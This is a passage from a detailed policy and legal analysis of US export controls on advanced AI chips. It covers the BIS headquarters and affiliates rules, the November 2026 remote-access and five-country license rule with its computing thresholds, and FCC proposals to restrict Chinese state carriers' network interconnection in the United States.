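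BIS could reply that it had suspended only what was new in the Diffusion Rule, and that the headquarters requirement dated from 2023. It also can't repeal a regulation by press release, so the text stayed in force even while BIS chose not to apply it. This seems the better reading of the law. But BIS didn't say this in May 2025, when one sentence would have settled the question, and Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity since then about which parts of the Diffusion Rule were still valid.

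### The guidance of May 31, 2026

In response to questions, BIS confirmed a little over a year after its announcement that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). Its policy of non-enforcement applied only to buyers that had no parent or headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Exporters selling to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia, for example, should continue to apply for licenses unless a permitted License Exception was available.

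Trade lawyers called the guidance a clarification because BIS had not changed the text of any regulation. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says it resolved an ambiguity that the rollback of the Diffusion Rule had created. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) warns that the pause was narrower than some in the industry may have assumed, and that exporters couldn't rely on a buyer's location alone. Liu's *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce nevertheless accused the United States of abusing export controls. Chinese companies had been turning to data centers in Southeast Asia as Nvidia's best chips became harder to get at home, so the guidance mattered to them even if it didn't change the law.

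How much it mattered depends on how many chips Chinese subsidiaries had bought without a license, and the evidence on this is poor. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which one unnamed source in the chip supply chain put the number in the hundreds of thousands. An anonymous, undated paper warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" had also been circulating in Washington. The source's figure would be very large if it is right, since even 200,000 B200s would have a combined TPP of 7.2 billion, nine times the Diffusion Rule's cap for a middle-tier country.

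There are reasons to doubt that unlicensed sales were common. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips in question, told Reuters that the guidance didn't affect it because the Commerce Department had already informed it of the license requirement by letter. It should therefore have been refusing such sales already. But server makers and distributors handle many of the chips after Nvidia, and a letter to Nvidia doesn't bind them. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap. Without shipment records, one can say only that unlicensed sales were possible and that somebody in the trade believed they were common.

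If BIS is right that the requirement never lapsed, each of these sales was a violation. BIS pointed companies to its voluntary disclosure procedure, which can reduce a penalty. But it also wrote that "bona fide" data center operators did not have to stop using, storing or servicing their chips because of the guidance, "until further notice". This let the Chinese companies that had bought chips in the interval go on using them. Without that assurance, a technician who replaced a fan in one of these servers might have broken the ban on knowingly dealing with goods involved in a violation.

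Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, pointed to a second gap the guidance left. According to Tolomia, he argued that chip factories such as TSMC no longer had to check as carefully that their advanced chips weren't going to Chinese shell companies. The presumption that an unknown designer's chip falls under 3A090.a still applied, but it had little effect if such a chip could go to a shell company in Singapore without a license. BIS returned to this problem in November 2026.

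### The 50 percent affiliates rule

The headquarters rule covers AI chips and Chinese companies of every kind. BIS used an ownership test for the Entity List, whose members had been able to buy through unlisted subsidiaries. On September 29, 2025, it extended the list's restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together owned 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. It applied the same test to a list of military end users and to some people under financial sanctions.

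Take a data center company in Johor with three shareholders:

- A holding company in Singapore owns 30 percent. A listed Chinese chip designer owns 60 percent of the holding company.
- A listed Chinese server maker owns 25 percent.
- Malaysian investors own the other 45 percent.

The chip designer owns more than half of the holding company (60 percent), so the holding company is restricted too, and its whole 30 percent share of the Johor company counts. Adding the server maker's 25 percent gives 55 percent, so an exporter needs a license to sell to the Johor company. The rule does not multiply shares along the chain, which would give the chip designer only 18 percent (60 percent of 30 percent) and the two listed firms together 43 percent.

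If the chip designer cut its stake in the holding company to 49 percent, the holding company's 30 percent would no longer count. The total would fall to 25 percent and the restriction would no longer apply to the Johor company, though little would have changed in practice. BIS tried to limit such maneuvers by treating a large minority stake as a warning sign. An exporter that knew a buyer had a listed owner also had to find out the size of the owner's stake, and needed a license if it couldn't.

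That was a lot of work for exporters, because ownership records in China are often incomplete and the Entity List no longer named everyone it applied to. The rule also covered many more Chinese companies at once. On October 9, 2025, Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers worldwide need for magnets and electronics, and applied its own half-ownership test to some foreign buyers. Three weeks later, Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to suspend both sides' measures for a year.

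The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the affiliates rule from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026, "absent a future extension". After that date, an exporter can't assume the rule is still on hold without checking for an extension.

The affiliates rule makes little difference to AI chip sales to wholly Chinese-owned companies, because the headquarters rule already requires a license for them. It matters more for companies like the one in Johor, which has its headquarters in Malaysia and no single majority owner. It also covers ordinary data center equipment, such as power supplies and cooling systems, if that equipment is subject to the EAR.

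### The five-country license requirement of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its replacement for the Diffusion Rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule has two main license requirements. One, on rented computing power, covers data centers anywhere that supply large amounts of it to Chinese companies. The other covers sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS included an unusual note in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), saying that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

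The five-country requirement applies to local and foreign companies, except buyers that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. Microsoft or Amazon can therefore bring chips to its own data center in Johor without a license under this part of the rule, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. A Chinese company can't use the exclusion by registering a subsidiary in California, because the headquarters rule would still apply to it.

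Whoever exports, reexports or transfers chips under the exclusion has to report the transaction to BIS, according to Morrison Foerster. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026) describes monthly reports that identify the equipment, its processing power, the quantities, the recipients and the other parties involved. These reports will give BIS a running record of how many chips American companies take to these countries, which it lacked when the sales needed no paperwork.

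The table shows how the rules have treated different buyers of an H200 or a better chip.

| Buyer | From November 2023 | Diffusion Rule as written | From November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company in Shanghai | License | License | License |
| Its subsidiary in Malaysia | License (some exporters doubted this from May 2025) | License | License |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | No license | License above a yearly allowance, with a national cap | License |
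| American company in Malaysia | No license | License or general approval, with limits | No license, but a reporting duty |
| German company in Germany | No license | Exception available | No license |

The Malaysian company's position is closer to what it would have been under the Diffusion Rule than one might expect, given that the administration dropped that rule for treating friendly countries as second-tier. But the new rule is much less strict for American cloud companies, which no longer face percentage limits on what they build abroad. It also affects only five countries, compared with more than a hundred under the old rule.

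The commerce secretary need only consult either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser before adding a country to the list. BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It said it might respond with import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system, or Entity List designations for the foreign companies and people involved.

The November rule also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the worldwide license requirement, several License Exceptions and the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts: the exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. BIS also restored the older license requirements for countries in groups D:1 and D:4. The headquarters rule remains, and BIS described it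 in the new text as existing law, so the argument about whether it lapsed now matters mostly for chips sold before May 31, 2026.

BIS also addressed part of McGuire's second gap by giving chip factories fewer ways to show that a chip is harmless when its designer is in a place that needs a license for AI chips. These places now include Singapore and Malaysia.

### Why these five countries, and how they responded

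The official reason is that the five countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This is easy to understand for the four in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies have moved much of their foreign computing there, and many companies buy goods through Singapore for delivery elsewhere. A few days before the rule came out, the press also reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had allegedly passed billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

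Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). It was asking US officials about the details and working with the affected companies. Kirida Bhaopichitr, Thailand's vice minister for commerce, said the country was prepared for the rule and would look more closely at data centers: "We don’t want to be a hub for transshipment". Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking its industry about the effect on investment. Three days before the rule, Malaysia had announced that it was checking with customs whether companies had reexported any of the chips they brought in and, if so, whether they had done so legally. None of these governments openly opposed the rule in its first days, perhaps because they want American chips and don't want a reputation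 for smuggling.

Data center operators were more cautious about the rule's importance. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American company Digital Realty, pointed out that it was "still an interim rule". It is already binding, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and can revise it afterward.

It is harder to explain why the rule covers Brazil. Queiroz found that the rule names no Brazilian company and cites no specific case of diversion, and concluded that Washington was acting as a precaution. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason is a project under construction at the port of Pecém, in the northeastern state of Ceará. Souza's newspaper column *Data center no Brasil* also points to Ceará, where ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has a data center project. This is a plausible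 guess, but BIS has not confirmed it. It also fits the other half of the November rule better, since ByteDance would be accessing chips in Ceará that would not have to leave Brazil.

The requirement comes at a bad time for Brazilian buyers. The government is offering incentives for data centers through a program called Redata and plans to spend about 1 billion reais on an AI supercomputer that could need thousands of advanced chips. Queiroz notes that public institutions get no exemption. The Brazilian state may therefore need US permission to equip its own laboratory, while an American company building a data center in the same city would only have to make sure its supplier files the reports.

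## Rented computing power in foreign data centers

Until November 2026, a Chinese AI lab could legally rent the Nvidia chips that US rules stopped it from buying. The chips were in a third country and belonged to another company, and the lab used them over the internet. BIS has now restricted this with a new section of the EAR, § 744.24, which requires a license to supply chips to a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

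### Training a model from a distance

After November 2023, the company in Hangzhou needed a license to buy H100s through its Malaysian subsidiary, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian-owned firm. Its engineers would log in from Hangzhou, upload the training text and start the run. The heavy traffic between chips would stay on fast cables inside the Johor data center. During the run, the engineers would only send instructions and read measurements, so the distance would barely slow them down.

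When the run ends, the company downloads the model's weights. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in less than half an hour. The company can then run the model in China on whatever chips it has, or leave it in Johor and serve customers from there.

Uploading the training data can take much longer, especially if it includes video. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center.

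A lab that rents chips abroad pays the operator's profit margin and may lose access when the contract ends. But it doesn't need a US license or a smuggler, and it gets newer chips than it could buy at home. Chinese firms now dominate the market for renting such chips in Southeast Asia, according to the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026).

### Why export law did not cover renting

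The EAR apply to items, meaning goods, software and technology. A company that rents a chip gets a service, the use of a machine that stays where it is, and receives no item from the operator.

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. Similarly, it did not consider a company to be exporting software if it let foreigners use a program on its American server, as long as they couldn't download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology. An operator in Johor could therefore let customers in Hangzhou use ten thousand H100s without a license, although an exporter needed one to ship a single H100 to Hangzhou.

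Some limits did apply to the most dangerous uses of rented chips. In a policy statement of May 2025, BIS warned that exporters might need a license to supply chips to a cloud company if they knew the company would use them to train models for Chinese parties, and that the models were meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. American companies and citizens also face limits on supporting such work. But a cloud operator, who usually sees how many chips a customer is using and for how long, may not know what the finished model is for.

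BIS could have withdrawn the 2009 opinion, since it was only an interpretation, but that would have left the harder question of whether the statute covers rented computing power. The Export Control Reform Act lets the government control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, along with some activities of Americans. A Malaysian company renting out its own computer is probably not doing any of these things.

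### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department first proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. The department based the proposal on emergency powers rather than export law, so the 2009 opinion was no obstacle.

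Under the proposal, officials would have learned more about Chinese customers, but those customers could still have rented chips. It also covered only American cloud companies and their resellers, so a Malaysian-owned operator with a data center full of H100s would not have had to report anything. The department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that the reporting requirement was based on.

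The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let the government control remote access, as it already can exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could then require a license for the rental itself, wherever the chip was and whenever it got there. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in 2025, and the House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. Lawler told Congress that existing controls let China "access our tech through the cloud", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November 2026, and it was not among the three chip measures that press reports listed in the December defense bill.

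BIS has set conditions on remote use in individual licenses. For example, its January 2026 rule on H200 sales, published in the Federal Register, requires customer screening. But these conditions apply only to chips that BIS has licensed for China, and most rented chips were never in China.

### How the November rule came about

By August 2026, a small group in the administration was working on a broader rule, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*. That month, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described the plan as a cut-down version of the Diffusion Rule and said the administration might share it with industry as soon as September.

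The subject became a scandal in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diversion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the remote access rule could help the department answer its critics.

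BIS released the rule on November 16, the day Trump left for a trip to Asia, where he expected to meet President Xi. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which surprised a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes the fellow as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The scandal probably affected when the rule was released and who wrote it, but work on it had begun months earlier.

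### How section 744.24 works

The new section controls the chips rather than the rental contract. Suppose a cloud company in Osaka orders 2,000 B200s from the server maker in Texas and plans to rent them to an AI lab in Beijing. Before November 19, the sale needed no license, because the buyer isn't Chinese and Japan is not one of the five countries for which the same rule requires a license based on destination. The sale now needs a license because the company plans to rent the chips to the Beijing lab.

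The first step is to check whether the section covers the product. It covers data center chips under 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory sold separately, and computers under 4A090. It also covers associated software and technology, and related ".z" items, which are products in other entries of the control list that also meet the AI chip criteria, such as encryption hardware.

The second step concerns what the exporter knows. The server maker needs a license if it has "knowledge", at the time of the sale, that the chips will go into a data center that will provide more than the permitted amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers thoroughly, including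 any indirect Chinese ownership or control. Indirect access counts, so the Osaka company can't avoid the requirement by renting to a reseller in Dubai that rents to the lab in Beijing.

The permitted total is 12 million TPP. The 2,000 B200s come to 72 million, so the server maker must apply for a license if the lab is to use even a fifth of them.

BIS reviews these applications case by case, a more lenient standard than the presumption of denial it applies to most sales of the best chips to Chinese companies. A lab might therefore be allowed to rent a chip that it could not get permission to buy.

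*Changes of use.* Now suppose the Osaka company had only Japanese customers when it bought the chips, and takes on the Beijing lab a year later. The exporter did nothing wrong. BIS can still treat the new contract as a transfer of the chips, even though they don't move, because the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. The Osaka company would then need its own license before it went over the limit. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the company that has the chips took no part in the original export.

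Section 744.24 has no de minimis exemption. American chips built into a foreign product remain covered if anyone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use, even if the chips fall below the usual 25 percent limit. For example, a Japanese manufacturer that built $2 million worth of American chips into a $10 million system could not use that limit to argue that the system was beyond BIS's reach.

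No license is needed for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters to online retailers and to ByteDance, but it is hard to apply because the same chips can rank videos at one time and train a language model at another. An operator that relies on it needs a way to tell which job is running.

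*Existing arrangements.* Data centers that were already providing more than the limit to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, 2026 (until February 17, 2027) to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS doesn't say in that passage that the continued rental would itself be a violation, perhaps because it is hard to identify a new export or transfer when the chips, the customer and the use haven't changed. The threat is still serious, because an operator that can't buy Nvidia's next generation of chips will soon lose its customers. Shipments already on their way had a separate, conditional 30-day grace period.

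The section appears not to cover chips inside the United States. BIS describes it as applying to overseas data centers, and a chip that an American cloud company installs in Virginia has never been exported. It also cannot be transferred in-country, because that term refers to transfers within a foreign country. A Chinese lab that rents the chip there would still be using a service that the 2009 opinion put outside the EAR. Wiley Rein therefore concludes that BIS has materially narrowed its old position but not completely overturned it. The Remote Access Security Act could extend the controls to the remaining cases.

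### What 12 million TPP buys

Dividing the limit by each chip's TPP gives the number of chips at which an operator needs a license.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to pass the limit | Servers with eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 759 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72. At the B200's TPP, a rack totals about 2.6 million, so four racks stay under the limit and a fifth exceeds it. The chips in these racks are slightly faster, at around 40,000 TPP each, which brings four racks to 11.5 million. Four or five racks would take up only a small part of a modern data center.

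The limit is very small next to the clusters that train leading models. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,000 or so H800s was modest by American standards, but its combined TPP of about 32 million was more than two and a half times the limit. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI was already using 100,000 H100s at one site, with a combined TPP of about 1.6 billion, some 130 times the limit. If the 300 servers in the Wall Street Journal's story each held eight H100s, their combined TPP would have been 38 million, also well over the limit.

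A lab just under the limit could still do useful work. Training the model with 100 billion parameters from the earlier example would take about 475 years on one H100 but about seven and a half months on 758 of them, which is slow but possible. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, would take more than ten years on the same chips. Smaller jobs, such as testing an idea or giving an existing model some further training, would fit easily within the limit.

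BIS says it set the threshold at a level of computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models. A Chinese company can exceed it by serving its foreign customers from Singapore, even if it trains nothing there. Only the computing power that an operator supplies to Chinese companies counts, so a large operator with a few small Chinese customers may stay below the threshold. Garcia Herrero calls the threshold low and says it covers almost any AI data center, which is true of data centers that supply most of their chips to Chinese customers.

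TPP measures speed, so on its face the limit does not depend on how long the chips are rented. A lab would exceed it by renting 800 H100s for a weekend but not by renting 700 for a year, which provides well over a hundred times as much computing. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how capacity is added up among the main issues companies should consider commenting on.

### Splitting the work across sites

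An obvious response to such a low limit is to rent a little computing power in each of many data centers. A lab would need 14 data centers to assemble 10,000 H100s while staying under the limit at each one.

BIS anticipated part of this by counting "linked data centers" together. These are sites whose networks let them share resources, distribute work and copy data so that they function as one. An operator with three halls in Johor on a common network therefore can't stay below the limit by putting 700 H100s for the same Chinese customer in each.

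The definition fits large training runs fairly well, because sites that train one model together need good connections and begin to look like a single data center. But much of a lab's work doesn't need those connections. A lab can test one idea in Japan and another in Germany, generate training data in a third country and serve customers from a fourth. If four unrelated companies own those sites, the link between them is hard to see, because each company would know only about its own chips and only the lab would know the total.

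The case is harder when the customer connects the sites. Researchers have developed training methods in which distant groups of chips work separately for long stretches and exchange results only occasionally. If a lab uses such a method across two operators' sites over the ordinary internet, the sites are arguably sharing a workload. But neither operator set this up, and neither may be able to see it, so a license requirement that depended on whether sites share a workload would be hard for operators to follow.

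Operators may also reorganize for legitimate reasons. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This makes compliance easier to demonstrate, but it could also help an operator keep each portion serving Chinese customers below 12 million TPP. BIS may have trouble telling which motive an operator has.

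### Who has to get the license

The rule is easiest to apply when one company buys the chips, runs them and rents them out. Many data centers divide these roles. An investment fund in Singapore may own the chips, while a property company owns the building and a cloud company runs the servers and signs the contract with a lab in Beijing. The exporter may have delivered the chips two years earlier, and the lab may never have dealt with the fund.

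BIS writes that if the use changes after export, the license is the responsibility of "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". The phrase leaves unclear which party is responsible first and whether "owner" means the owner of the chips or of the data center. The cloud company seems the natural choice, since it decides whom to serve and knows how much each customer uses. But the fund has more to lose if BIS cuts off future chips, and it may learn about the customer only by reading the cloud company's contracts.

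Lenders face the same problem because a bank that finances a data center may have a claim on its chips and depends on its rent. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of November 25 that banks and funds had slowed or paused financing for projects serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though nobody had reported a cancellation. Banks were asking for export control clauses before they would lend. By stating who must apply for the license and who pays if it isn't granted, these clauses may settle between the companies what BIS left open.

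### Whether the earlier rentals were legal

BIS also made assertions in the rule about the legal status of data centers that were already serving Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable".

Part of the disagreement may be over the meaning of "for". BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and writes that exporters already needed a license to supply advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" a D:5 country or Macau. If "for" means that the Chinese company receives the chips, the requirement did not cover renting. But if a Malaysian firm ordered a thousand H100s because a lab in Hangzhou had agreed to rent all of them for three years, BIS could argue that the exporter had supplied them for the lab.

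The narrower reading looks stronger for ordinary cloud services. BIS had twice told the industry that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and Wiley Rein states that US export controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access before this rule. The House passed a bill to address that gap. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule for closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years", which implies that the practice had been legal. BIS has a better case against deals in which the Chinese tenant chose the chips, paid for them in advance and was the only user, because the operator then looks like a buyer in name only.

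Companies can't easily take the question to court in advance. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the judicial review that applies to other agencies, so a company might get a ruling only by defending itself against a penalty. An operator with an old contract may therefore hesitate to apply for a license within the 90 days, since it would have to describe the arrangement to BIS, which may consider it unlawful.

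### The first reactions

Alibaba was among the first Chinese companies to respond. On the day the rule took effect, it warned that the restrictions could affect some of its plans for data centers abroad and said it was still assessing the consequences (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). The company had just reported that revenue from its AI cloud and computing business had risen 53 percent in a year, to nearly 61 billion yuan ($9 billion). Much of its AI cloud revenue comes from customers inside China, so the restrictions most immediately threaten its expansion abroad and its supply of chips for its own models.

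Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said more bluntly on an earnings call that the rule "sets everyone back in China", regardless of when a company had begun leasing or building abroad. He said it would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. This is better evidence than a politician's statement because Lau was speaking to investors and had no obvious reason to exaggerate bad news. He also said that Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips in the longer run and that the domestic industry was progressing very fast.

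James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told Chan that Chinese AI firms still depended heavily on Nvidia's best chips and that the rule cut off a huge portion of their access. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, had estimated in October that rented chips abroad could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Buying chips is hardly an alternative at the moment, since Nvidia says it is "no longer shipping" the H200, even though the government approved some sales to China. The Chinese government called the remote access restrictions "economic coercion".

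All these reactions came before BIS had decided many, or perhaps any, applications under the new section. Case-by-case review would let it refuse nearly all of them or approve most with conditions. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), from Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, describes a choice between a transactional approach to Beijing and robust enforcement of controls on chips and computing power, and expects something in between. If the transactional approach prevails, the US could trade licenses to rent computing power in negotiations, as it did with the 50 percent affiliates rule in 2025.

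## Restrictions on Chinese internet connections in the United States

A Chinese lab needs an internet connection to use chips remotely. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which is independent of the Commerce Department and BIS, regulates the companies that carry communications in the United States. On April 30, 2026, the FCC proposed new limits on China's three big state-owned carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, and asked whether to ban American carriers from connecting with them at all. Its stated concern is espionage and the interception of American traffic, not AI chips.

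### How networks exchange traffic

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each can deliver data only to its own customers, so it needs links to other networks to reach everyone else. Such a link, called an interconnection, consists of a physical connection and an agreement about what traffic each side will accept. Two large networks often exchange their customers' traffic for free ("peering"), while a smaller network usually pays a larger one to carry its data to the rest of the internet ("transit").

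A carrier that wants to exchange traffic in Los Angeles, for example, can rent a rack or a locked cage in a data center where many other networks already have equipment, and install its routers there. This is its point of presence (PoP). It can connect to another network by having the building's operator run a cable, called a cross-connect, between their equipment. It can also connect to many networks at once through an internet exchange point, a shared switch that lets each member trade traffic with any other member that agrees.

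Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to determine where to send data. Each network announces which internet addresses it can reach, and its neighbors pass the announcement on. BGP has no built-in check that an announcement is true. If a network announces another company's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, nearby routers may start sending it that company's traffic. The network could then copy the data before passing it on, though encryption would hide most of the contents.

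### A packet from Shanghai to Virginia

Suppose an engineer in Shanghai logs in to a rented server in Ashburn, Virginia. Her computer splits her data into small packets, each marked with the server's address. Her office buys its connection from China Telecom, whose routers send the packets through an international gateway and into a cable under the Pacific. The three state carriers run nearly all of China's gateways, so her packets would probably leave through one of them even if her office used another provider.

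The packets arrive on the West Coast by undersea cable and reach China Telecom's point of presence in Los Angeles. A router there sends them through a cross-connect to an American carrier, which takes them to Ashburn and delivers them to the cloud company. The FCC wants to restrict this handover. But China Telecom could instead hand the packets to another company in Tokyo or Singapore, before they reach the United States.

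### The FCC's powers and the Covered List

Under section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934, a company needs the FCC's permission to operate as a common carrier, which offers telecommunications to the public for a fee. The FCC reviews applications for international service one by one. It gave all carriers "blanket" permission for domestic service in 1999, so a company can start that service without applying. The FCC can withdraw either kind of permission.

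A 2019 law also requires the FCC to publish the Covered List, which names communications equipment and services that pose "an unacceptable risk" to national security. The FCC can add to the list only if it has a finding from a national security agency, an interagency body or the Commerce Department, or a designation that Congress made in a 2018 defense law. The list includes equipment from Huawei and ZTE and the services of the three state carriers.

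BIS's Entity List restricts what suppliers may send to a Chinese company, while the FCC's Covered List restricts what the company may sell or operate in the United States. The FCC generally treats a company as an affiliate of a listed firm at an ownership stake of more than 10 percent, compared with 50 percent in BIS's affiliates rule.

The FCC had acted against all three carriers before 2026. In 2019 it refused China Mobile's American subsidiary permission for international service. It revoked China Telecom's domestic and international permissions in 2021 and did the same to China Unicom and two smaller companies, Pacific Networks and ComNet, in 2022. It found that Beijing could use the companies to "access, monitor, store, disrupt, and/or misroute" American communications, and federal appeals courts upheld the revocations. In July 2026 it turned down a new applicant, Digitalsystem Technology,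 an American firm with Chinese links, and announced that it was adding the firm to the Covered List, according to South China Morning Post's *FCC denies US firm with Chinese links approval to provide telecoms services* (2026).

The three carriers remained in the country despite this. The FCC currently interprets section 214 as not covering internet-based services, so a carrier without permission can still keep routers in American data centers, rent out space there and sell internet transit. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, calls this an "End Run" around the rules.

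### What the FCC proposed

The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026), or FCC 26-29, is a notice of proposed rulemaking, which the agency uses to invite comments. Nothing in it binds anyone until the commissioners adopt a final order, and it includes draft rule text for only one measure.

| Measure | How far the FCC went in April 2026 |
|---|---|
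| End blanket domestic permission for firms on the Covered List and their affiliates | Proposed, with draft rule text |
| Revoke the blanket permission that such firms already use, perhaps automatically after six months | Asked how to do it |
| Forbid carriers to interconnect with firms that lack permission on security grounds | Tentatively concluded that it has the power, and asked whether to use it |
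| Forbid interconnection with any PoP or data center that a listed firm owns or operates | Asked whether to do it |
| Forbid FCC license holders to have other dealings in the United States with firms that lost or never got international permission | Asked whether to do it, and whether it has the power |

The FCC asked only about a ban on interconnection with the three carriers' data centers in the United States. TelecomTV went further in *FCC votes for further crackdown on Chinese telcos and tech*, saying the agency was getting closer to blocking the carriers from running data centers in the country. Under an interconnection ban, a carrier could keep its building and servers, though they would be worth much less without outside connections.

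The FCC's governing statute requires carriers to interconnect with "other telecommunications carriers". To get around this duty, the FCC proposes to read those words as excluding any company that, for security reasons, lacks permission. It would then treat a connection with such a company as an "unreasonable practice", which the statute already forbids. As a precedent, it cites its robocall rules, which require phone companies to stop accepting calls from any phone company the FCC removes from its robocall database.

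This argument works better for telephone calls than for internet traffic. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads the ban as aimed at traditional agreements between carriers (*FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority for Covered List*, 2026). The firm notes that the FCC doesn't specifically mention connections between internet networks but could include them in a final rule. If the FCC leaves them out, the two carriers could keep exchanging the engineer's packets in Los Angeles, unless they do so under an agreement that also covers ordinary telecommunications.

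The FCC also left room for exceptions. According to TLP's *FCC Publishes Domestic 214 Covered-List-Based Revocation NPRM in Federal Register* (2026), the FCC added questions to its earlier draft about waiving the ban for specific PoPs and how narrowly to apply it. For example, it could let the Chinese carriers connect only at a few approved sites.

The comment periods ran into the summer. In August 2026 a House committee still described the proposal as pending, and the FCC does not appear to have adopted any part of it since. American carriers can therefore still interconnect with all three Chinese companies.

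### What the carriers kept in the United States

The House Select Committee on China had subpoenaed the carriers' American subsidiaries and questioned eight witnesses under oath. Its report, *Stranger Pings* (2026), found that the carriers had stayed "deeply embedded in the U.S. internet ecosystem". China Telecom had ten PoPs in seven metropolitan areas, and about a quarter of the transmission equipment on its American network still came from Huawei. China Unicom used roughly ten data centers. China Mobile, which had never received permission for international service, had entries for 39 PoPs in 27 buildings, with a total capacity of up to 1,380 gigabits per second.

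Staff in China and Hong Kong ran much of this equipment. China Telecom's customers reported faults to a call center in Shanghai, and a China Mobile witness said of the American subsidiary, "We don’t have network engineers." China Telecom's subsidiary kept no logs of traffic flows, so it couldn't have reconstructed a diversion. This evidence is the committee's strongest because it comes from the companies' own documents and employees. It shows that the parent companies could interfere with traffic, but not that they did.

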